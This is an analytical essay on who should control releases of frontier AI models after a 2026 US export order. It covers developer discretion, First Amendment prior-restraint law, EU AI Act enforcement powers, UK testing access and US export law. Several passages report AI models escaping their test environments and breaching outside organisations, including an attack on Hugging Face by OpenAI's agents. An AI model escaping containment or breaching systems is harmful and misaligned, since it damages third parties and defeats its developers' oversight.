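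The size thresholds weaken the charge about small rivals because they would exempt the smallest companies. Companies about to cross the thresholds have the most to fear, because they would have to bring in evaluators and produce regular risk reports just as they began to compete with the leaders.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since investors value a company more if officials cannot withdraw its main product overnight. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's framework, the government probably could not have removed Fable 5 over Amazon's finding unless an evaluator had judged the fault far more serious than the company did. Amodei also says the company intends to spend substantial money to support its legislative proposal.

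But Anthropic published the framework before the order, so it did not design the framework to win that dispute. It also asked for a government power to block releases, which its main competitors left out of their plans. An evaluator under OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Google's plan, which its president of global affairs describes in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), relies on voluntary audits checked by an industry-backed body under federal oversight. If Anthropic had wanted only to protect its sales, either design would have served it better.

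## The view that the developer should decide

Under OpenAI's and Google's plans, government experts would test a model and report what they found, and the developer would then decide whether to release, delay or change it. Formally, the United States already leaves this decision to developers, since the June 2 executive order disclaims any mandatory licence, but people who hold this view want that to be true in practice too.

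Supporters of this view still want developers to be subject to the law. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued for punishing concrete harms after they happen instead of limiting what developers may release. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly criticises the US government's response to Chinese open-weight models. It objects that officials turned to trade and sanctions tools, although the conduct they described was fraudulent API access and chip smuggling, which the government can pursue without restricting anyone's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the general position as regulating the uses of AI and leaving developers free to experiment without licences, though they themselves prefer rules that apply to large developers as companies.

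### Why the developer might judge better

A developer knows how it trained the model, and it sees every day how customers use it and what trouble its safeguards cause them. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Fable 5 handed requests flagged as possible misuse to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that some users complained this happened with ordinary questions. Anthropic also insisted on keeping business customers' data for 30 days to trace misuse, which drove away some large companies. It was therefore willing to lose some business for safety.

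Officials have an incentive to hold models back. They will get the blame if they clear a model and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, but few people will notice the flaws that defenders failed to find while they waited for it. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had joined OpenAI by July, predicting that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had some safety standard. His prediction went too far, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within weeks, although nobody had published a standard.

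The developer's knowledge is a better reason to let it choose the repair than to let it decide whether one is needed, since it was Amazon's researchers who found the fault in Fable 5.

### What the security executives asked for

Cybersecurity executives and experts were among the first to object to the June order. They published an open letter on June 14 that had more than 100 signatories by the next day, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026). The signatories argued that taking away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" was dangerous while China's models were only months behind.

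The letter's signatories asked the government to lift the order and to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. They wanted some regulation, but wanted it to be minimal and transparent. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers that helped draft the letter, said in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that it believes nation-states have a right to regulate their companies. The letter therefore supports the case for a published process at least as much as the case for developer discretion.

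The signatories also wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many signatories regularly used other models. This weakens the government's case, because attackers could use those models too, but it also means defenders lost less when Anthropic switched its models off. Teams that had built their work around Fable or Mythos and could not switch quickly probably lost the most.

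### Favouritism, and the investors who went quiet

A company that needs an official's permission has a reason to please that official. If developers made the final decision, officials would have less to offer companies in exchange for favors. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a White House that says AI should not be regulated but intervenes in particular companies without clear rules. Techdirt cites reports that the administration was furious with Meta for refusing to let it vet models before release, but mentions no penalty.

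In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm and campaigned against President Biden's AI policy, explained why they were backing Trump. Horowitz compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that drives 500 miles an hour. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that Andreessen called the Biden administration's push to centralise AI "absolutely horrifying" in 2024, and that David Sacks endorsed the remark in March 2026.

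In May Sacks told Trump that federal review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Fortune (2026) reported that he and the Silicon Valley part of Trump's base had prevailed for the time being. Yet by June 13 Sacks was defending an order that had taken two models off the market, which Biden never did. Masnick noted that some investors also defended the order, while others were conspicuously quiet. By late June Techdirt could find no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted backing Trump.

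Techdirt argues that the investors cared about access to power, not policy. It relies on an interview with the investor Jason Calacanis, who said business people prefer a president they can bargain with to one who doesn't return their calls. Calacanis said he was explaining Silicon Valley's view, not giving his own. The investors may instead have been consistent, since Horowitz said in 2024 that regulation should wait until something happened that needed it, and a working jailbreak might qualify. Their silence also doesn't mean they approved, and Sacks criticised the limits on GPT-5.6 later that month. But investors who objected loudly to Biden's milder measures and said nothing about Trump's have made it harder to treat their earlier objections as a matter of principle.

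Constantin (2026) recounts in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that other industry figures, executives at frontier AI companies, complained to Politico that the improvised approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. They asked for a formal framework, which is closer to the demand for a published law than to the view that the developer should decide.

Commercial interest also seems to affect which freedoms companies defend. In July Nvidia, which sells the chips that run AI models, organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign.

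### Prior restraint

The constitutional argument for letting developers decide rests on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, so it doesn't depend on trusting developers. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. The classic example is requiring a licence to publish. If a censor refuses one, the public never sees the material and cannot judge whether the censor was right. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, over the government's national security objections.

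In 1981, Justice Department lawyers reviewed a plan to require licences for sharing technical data with foreigners. In *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, they said they thought courts would quite likely strike the plan down because it covered so much protected speech. They added that the rules could cover far more conduct if they punished people afterwards instead of requiring a licence first. Supporters of developer discretion want something close to this for AI.

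### The fight over encryption software

The question arose directly for software in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption programs as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written one called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

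Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that year that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then the Clinton administration was moving encryption to the Commerce Department's export regulations, the same rules that Commerce Secretary Lutnick used against Anthropic. Patel ruled against the encryption controls in those regulations too. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, that they did not always face a firm deadline, and that courts could not meaningfully review their decisions. It stressed that it was not ruling that all software is speech.

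Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export the chapter electronically. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional rather than expressive. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the ruling in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should also weigh what the code can do. It called for an intermediate test, which lets the government restrict such code if the restriction serves a substantial interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

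Neither case ended the controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence, provided they notified the government. The Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its panel's opinion in Bernstein's case to rehear it, but never did so. A judge dismissed what was left of his suit in 2003. The Sixth Circuit's ruling survives, but it sent Junger's case back without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

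Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits, because American software companies had complained for years that foreign rivals were selling products they could not. The government also kept some controls on encryption. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have historically fared far worse on digital goods than on physical goods.

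### Whether weights or answers are speech

Supporters of developer discretion would like model weights to be treated like source code under the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024) rejects the comparison in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as pure speech, but concedes that the point is contestable.

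Rozenshtein has the stronger argument under the reasoning in the encryption cases, because a programmer can learn something by reading Snuffle, but nobody can learn much by reading a model's billions of numbers. That may not settle the law, however. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

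Customers of a hosted model such as Fable 5 never receive the weights, so the answers matter more. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for protecting the answers because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails, much as an editor does. Salib, in the Washington University Law Review, argues instead that speech needs a protected speaker and an AI system isn't one. He would give answers weaker, indirect protection, like that given to loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT can name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so the answer is hard to treat as the company's message.

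That reply doesn't answer Barthold's first reason, which depends on the reader's rights. But the reason is hard to apply to the June order. The Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, so an order that reached only them would be fairly safe from this objection. The June order cut off Americans as well, though the government could say that happened because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality.

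Whether an order is defensible also depends on what officials want changed. Working attack code is close to a tool, so the intermediate test from Junger's case might well allow a government to require a classifier that blocks it. An order to change a model's values or political outlook would be much harder to defend. An August essay in Lawfare predicts that regulators will try to rewrite the "constitutions" that some developers use to shape a model's behaviour, and urges free-speech scholars to prepare.

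Courts have only begun to consider such claims. The AI company xAI has challenged a California disclosure law as compelled speech. A judge refused in March to suspend the law, but said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, according to Lawfare.

### Protections for a licensing system

Congress may not have to wait for courts to decide whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the answer is unclear but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because the protections would give the law a better chance of surviving if weights turn out to be speech, and would give developers a fairer process even if they don't.

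The Supreme Court set out the basic procedural protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must go to court and prove its case, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. Other decisions require definite standards, so officials cannot refuse permission for reasons of their own. The table applies these tests to the June order and to two of the proposals for a statute, the AI Kill Switch Act and the strictest version of Anthropic's framework.

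| Protection | June order | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite standards | None published | A list of incidents | A list of violations |
| Government must go to court | No | No, the developer must sue | Yes |
| Only a brief restraint before a ruling | No time limit | No limit while a court considers the case | A temporary restriction lapses unless a court upholds it |
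| Prompt ruling | Export law excludes most ordinary court review | No deadline for the court | Expedited review |

The June order fails every test, largely for the reasons the Ninth Circuit gave in Bernstein's case. But a court might not apply the full list. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that content-neutral permit systems don't need to follow the *Freedman* procedures, and the government would surely argue that a test of cyber ability is content-neutral. Mark and Scher regard limits on API access as a prior restraint by an administrative agency, but think courts would probably permit them.

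So the First Amendment probably gives developers a claim to a fair procedure more than a right to release whatever they choose. This supports the case for a published law more than the case for letting the developer decide.

### Harm to people outside the sale

The most serious objection to letting the developer decide is that an attack using its model could harm those who never bought anything from it, such as a hospital whose network goes down. OpenAI itself warned in August that AI-enabled attacks endanger hospitals and water treatment plants, in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter that more than 100 companies signed.

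Supporters reply that liability makes the developer take such victims into account. They can sue for negligence, and a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a release carries a 2% chance of an attack that would cost outsiders $5 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. If a delay would remove the danger and cost the developer $40 million, a developer that expected to pay for all the damage would delay the release.

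If victims could recover only a quarter of their losses, though, the expected bill would fall to $25 million and the developer would do better to release. Victims of cyberattacks are unlikely to recover in full, because they would have to find out which model the attacker used and show that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, even though a criminal had deliberately acted in between. Compulsory insurance would help when developers cannot pay, and Congress could make it easier to prove a case. Neither measure would help much if the damage exceeded what any company or insurer could cover.

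Liability works better when the developer causes the harm itself. One example is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). Crellin's *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (2026) reports that models that escaped their test environments breached multiple organisations. A power to approve releases would not have stopped these breaches, but they weaken the case for leaving safety to a developer's own judgement.

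The blog post *Responsibility follows control* suggests a compromise based on drink-driving law. Drivers face alcohol limits, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls the decision it covers. The post would apply the same approach to AI and let a government block a release only in rare cases. Someone would still have to recognise those cases, and in June Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a particular jailbreak qualified.

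## The view that the buyer's country should have a say

Whether the president, Congress or the developer decides on a release, the decision is made in the United States, but many of the people it affects live elsewhere. An attacker with an American model can break into a hospital's network in Lyon as easily as one in Ohio, but no French official has a say in the model's safeguards. A European company that relies on the model can also lose access to it overnight, as happened on June 12.

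In July, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can produce working exploits in minutes or hours at a fraction of the cost of human experts. A major vulnerability can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market. A government facing the danger of such attacks wants to know what a new model can do before criminals get hold of it.

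A separate worry is that another government could cut off supply. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed AI of its own. To guard against attacks, a government needs some power to delay or change a model, but to protect its supply, it needs a promise that another government won't cut it off. The laws that buying countries have passed help much more with attacks than with supply.

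### How allied governments answered the June order

Allied governments said much less in public about the order than those lawmakers did, possibly because they wanted access to the next model and did not want to annoy the people who controlled it.

Some overseas organisations had reason to expect access. Many of those the administration had earlier approved for Mythos were overseas, and Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But the organisations for which Commerce Secretary Lutnick restored access on June 26 were American. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the new US framework. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond.

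Allies still seemed to be waiting for access in September. Anthropic announced that the next Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. The list of trusted partners is secret, so an allied government could be on it, but none appears to have said so publicly.

### What the European Commission can do

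The EU has a much stronger legal position than a government that relies on goodwill. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model may have systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

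The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It now has four main powers, which it exercises through its AI Office.

- Information: it can demand technical documents and other records from a developer.
- Evaluation: it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, it can ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have.
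- Measures: it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.
- Fines: it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same maximum to a developer that withholds information, denies access or ignores a requested measure.

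Because of the fines, a "request" to withdraw a model is close to an order. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. But before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

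The Commission also has a faster power, which resembles Lutnick's letter of June 12. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding, meaning initial evidence, that the developer has broken the act. A jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Fable 5 would probably not be enough by itself. The Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed to assess the risk properly or do enough about it.

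This ties a European emergency order to a published duty, which critics found missing in June. It protects the developer less in other ways, because the article creating the power sets no end date for the measures and does not require a hearing first.

The Commission has been cautious about using these powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice". It also has few people for the work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them working on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

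American retaliation is another deterrent. In July, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

### Whether the powers reach a model before release

No developer needs the Commission's approval to release a model. The act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*.

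Even so, some duties begin much earlier. The European Commission says developers must notify it if they know they are building a model of the most advanced kind. Its guidelines apply the act's duties from the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission can therefore learn a good deal about a model before it goes on sale in Europe, but mainly from its developer.

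The act exempts testing but also imposes duties during development, which is hard to reconcile. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) suggests that the exemption covers research and testing before anyone puts the model to use. On this reading, the act can apply once a developer uses the model in its own work, even if no customer has access, unless the model exists solely for scientific research. Pistillo treats the question as open, and the act does not explicitly mention internal use.

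The emergency power might also apply to a finished model just before launch, since the Commission can prevent a model "from being made available on the market". That wording seems to cover first sales as well as continuing ones. The Commission would still need evidence of an infringement, such as a missing risk assessment, so it could not block a model just to get more time to examine it. The developer could sell the model elsewhere in the meantime.

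### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major inquiries concern the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The inquiries depend on how far the exemption for testing extends.

By early September the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but it did not name them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's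 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

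Some lawyers doubt that the act covers the breaches, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could instead treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is plausible, since a duty to manage risk during development would mean little if it excluded the tests that developers use to measure risk. But the exemption explicitly mentions testing, and a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have a strong reason to ask the court to apply it literally.

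If the Commission loses, it will still have power over models on sale in Europe, but much less over what happens inside a laboratory in California, where the harm in these cases began. Restricting sales would not have prevented that harm.

### Britain's place in the queue

The UK had no comparable legal power when Washington intervened in its testing. Leading developers had voluntarily let its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, test their models before release. According to Bloomberg, the institute is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

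On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

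A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model to the institute.

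The American reason makes some sense, because each extra organisation with a copy or an account adds some risk of a leak. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so delaying the institute's access also delays British defences. The institute might also find faults that American testers miss, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had since withdrawn the request and that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The two companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it.

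The reversal restored permission but gave the institute no right to any particular model. The Straits Times does not report whether Anthropic then supplied Mythos 5.1, or whether American testers would still go first. The institute's access therefore depends on each developer being willing to provide it and on the White House not objecting again.

### When two governments want different things

A developer can often satisfy two governments if their demands concern the systems around a hosted model. It can run a stricter safety classifier for European customers than for American ones, or use the stricter one everywhere and accept that it will block more harmless requests. Demands for different changes to the model's training are much harder to satisfy, because the same underlying model usually serves every region. The developer might have to train and test two versions, or leave the smaller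 market.

Sometimes a developer could not obey both governments. For example, the Commission might ask for a model's weights to evaluate it while a US order like the June letter is in force. The Commission's testers would be foreign persons, so giving them the weights without a licence would expose the developer to criminal penalties in the United States. Refusing would expose it to a European fine, which could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Leaving the European market might not remove the risk of a fine, since the Commission has five years to fine a developer for past conduct.

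The two governments' logging requirements could also conflict. The Commission can tell a developer to switch off any logging that would track its testers. The US framework reportedly calls for detailed logs of who uses a model during the 30 days of government access. A developer that had both sets of testers on one system at the same time might have to break one rule or the other.

In such a conflict, an American developer would probably obey Washington. Its managers and most of its servers are under American jurisdiction, and in June the government showed that it could act quickly. A European fine would take months and go through a court. Anthropic's treatment of the British institute suggests that it would put Washington first, although in that case the UK had no legal claim for Anthropic to refuse.

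Giving every buyer's country a veto over a worldwide release could delay models even in countries that were happy to have them. If 20 governments each had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a model, the chance of at least one objection would be about 64%, so most frontier models would be delayed. The EU avoids this problem because its restrictions apply only to its own market. A mistaken European ban would mostly harm Europeans, who could press their own governments to lift it.

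But a ban in one market gives people there little protection against attacks from abroad. If the Commission kept a model out of Europe, a criminal in another country could still use it against a European hospital, while the hospital's security staff could not use it to find flaws first. The Commission can protect Europeans from such attacks only if its threat to close the market persuades the developer to improve the safeguards in every country. That may work for the EU, but a small country would have much less influence.

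The buyer's country therefore has a stronger case for early testing than for a veto. Testers in several countries can find more faults than testers in one, and a government that learns early what a model can do has time to prepare. Neither benefit requires every government to approve the release.

### What an agreement could settle

Governments could resolve some of these conflicts by agreeing on who tests a model and when. For example, American testers might go first for ten days, and allied testers could then join them for the rest of the 30-day period. This would give American agencies the head start they asked for in September and still let allies test the model before release. The United States could also exempt official testers in allied countries from export licences, so that developers could give them the access those countries' laws require.

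Agreement on test methods would save work and make the results easier to trust. Christoph notes that the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and South Korea already belong to a network that is developing shared approaches to evaluation. EU law would let the Commission use the results without a new treaty. If a developer offers, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. It could accept a classifier that American officials had already tested, provided they shared enough of the evidence. Sharing it could be difficult because the American test of cyber ability is classified.

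An agreement would do less to resolve differences in how much risk each government will accept. Two governments could read the same test results and still disagree about whether a model should be sold, and each would probably want to keep the final decision for its own market.

Supply is the hardest part to settle. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but the powers it gained in August don't let it force an American company to keep providing one. The United States could promise allies notice before a shutdown, or exempt hospitals and power companies by name, much as Lutnick exempted American institutions on June 26. It would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, which could cover another order like the one in June. A country that wanted firmer protection would need a second supplier, and that supplier's government might have its own export rules.

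## Whether US export law covers the use of a hosted model

Congress wrote US export law for goods, software and technical information that pass from one person to another. Customers of Fable 5 receive answers from a server, not a copy of the model. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 12 order could lawfully stop foreigners from using the model only if answering their questions counts as an export, and no court has decided that question. The regulations cover a model's weights fairly clearly and may cover some of its answers, but the case for covering every use is weak.

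A company needs an export licence only when it exports, re-exports or transfers an item that the regulations cover. An "is informed" letter can add a licence requirement to such a transaction, but it can't make other activities count as exports. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that Lutnick's letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept the chat service running and applied for licences only to transfer the models. Understandably, it didn't try this, since it faced criminal penalties if a court disagreed.

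### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. Section 4817 requires the president to run a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must include a public notice and comment period.

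The commerce secretary then sets controls on the technologies identified under subsection (a). The secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". So Congress expressly allowed letters like the one to Anthropic for technologies that the departments have already identified. But the departments don't appear to have identified frontier models through that process, and Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the order had no interagency review.

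Commerce could reply that an interim control would be pointless if public comment had to come first. That is a fair point about urgency, but "interim" more naturally refers to the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a full regulation for it. In their letter, the four House members who questioned Lutnick weakened their case slightly by citing subsection (b)(2)(B), which is about how strict a control should be, instead of subsection (a)(2), which contains the duty to take public comment.

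Lutnick's other ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, doesn't depend on that process. The section's general rule forbids a company to export any covered item without a licence if it knows the item is meant for military intelligence in certain countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela (Bureau of Industry and Security, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*). Paragraph (b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence even if the company doesn't know of any such intended use.

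The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis in the public record. It objects to the order's breadth, since no earlier requirement under these provisions covered every foreign person regardless of country or use. Commerce can answer that diversion goes through third parties, so a customer in a friendly country might pass the item on. But almost any useful product carries that risk, and if the risk were enough, BIS could turn a rule about spies in a handful of countries into a worldwide licence requirement for anything it chose.

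### Export, release and technology

The order covered exports abroad and deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States. Whether a chat session counts as either depends largely on how the regulations define "technology" and "release".

Technology, in this sense, is information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. The definition's list of examples includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI. Lutnick's letter didn't identify any item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

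A release has to reveal the technology. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release either, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. For example, a foreign engineer who walks past a locked filing cabinet of controlled blueprints has not received the technology in them.

BIS's definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. An American company can therefore let a French employee in Boston use a compiled program without making a deemed export, even if showing the employee the source code would require a licence. The exclusion doesn't apply to shipments abroad, so sending the same compiled program to Paris is an export.

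Section 734.7 excludes published software and technology from the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this exclusion a plausible argument for Anthropic, because so many people could use Fable 5. But Anthropic let the public use the model while keeping it on its own servers, which is hard to describe as publishing it. The exclusion fits even less well for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It fits much better for a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download.

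### Four cases

These definitions give different results depending on where a person is and what the person receives.

| Case | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian sends a prompt from Toronto | An answer from a US server | Probably not an export of the model, though the answer may be one |
| A Canadian employee in San Francisco uses the chat service | An answer, inside the United States | Probably not, unless the answer reveals controlled technology or source code |
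| The same employee works with the weights | The weights, inside the United States | Probably a deemed export to Canada |
| A foreign company downloads the weights | A copy of the weights abroad | Yes, unless the developer has published them |

In the Toronto case, assuming the server is in the United States, the text of the answer leaves the country and the model stays. The result could change if the server is elsewhere. A developer that runs its model on a server in Montreal exported the weights when it installed them there, and under Lutnick's letter it would have needed a licence to do so.

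The employee in San Francisco has an even better argument, because nothing crosses a border. Commerce would have to show that using the chat service reveals the model's technology, but the employee sees only a text box and an answer. If the employee were a lawful permanent resident, the order wouldn't apply.

Working with the weights is different, since whoever has them has the functioning model. Commerce's argument still has a gap, however. A person can learn about as little from reading weights as from reading object code, and if weights count as object code, showing them to an employee in San Francisco isn't a deemed export. In 2025, BIS instead classified weights as technology when it added them to its control list under the number 4E091, in which E stands for technology (software is marked D). BIS has since deleted that entry, but it is still good evidence of how the bureau understands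 weights.

The download is the easiest case because sending weights abroad is an export whether they are technology or software. A developer can't avoid this by sending an encrypted file and supplying the password later. The regulations also restrict sharing information that unlocks controlled software, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) clarified that this restriction covers object code. A customer's API key is different because it lets the customer use the model without unlocking a copy.

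Even a transaction that is clearly an export doesn't always need a licence. If no entry on the control list covers an item, a company generally needs a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and certain prohibited uses, or after receiving a letter like Lutnick's.

Rozenshtein points out that an order limited to the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, but mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers the company needed to repair the fault. This narrower order would have had the firmest legal basis, but it wouldn't have kept the model from the people officials were worried about.

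### The argument that using a model is as good as having it

Commerce's simplest argument is that, in practice, a foreign intelligence service doesn't need to own Mythos 5's weights if it can ask the model to find flaws in a power company's software. Similarly, Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observes that a foreigner who uses Photoshop on an American server gets the same use from it as someone who has installed it at home.

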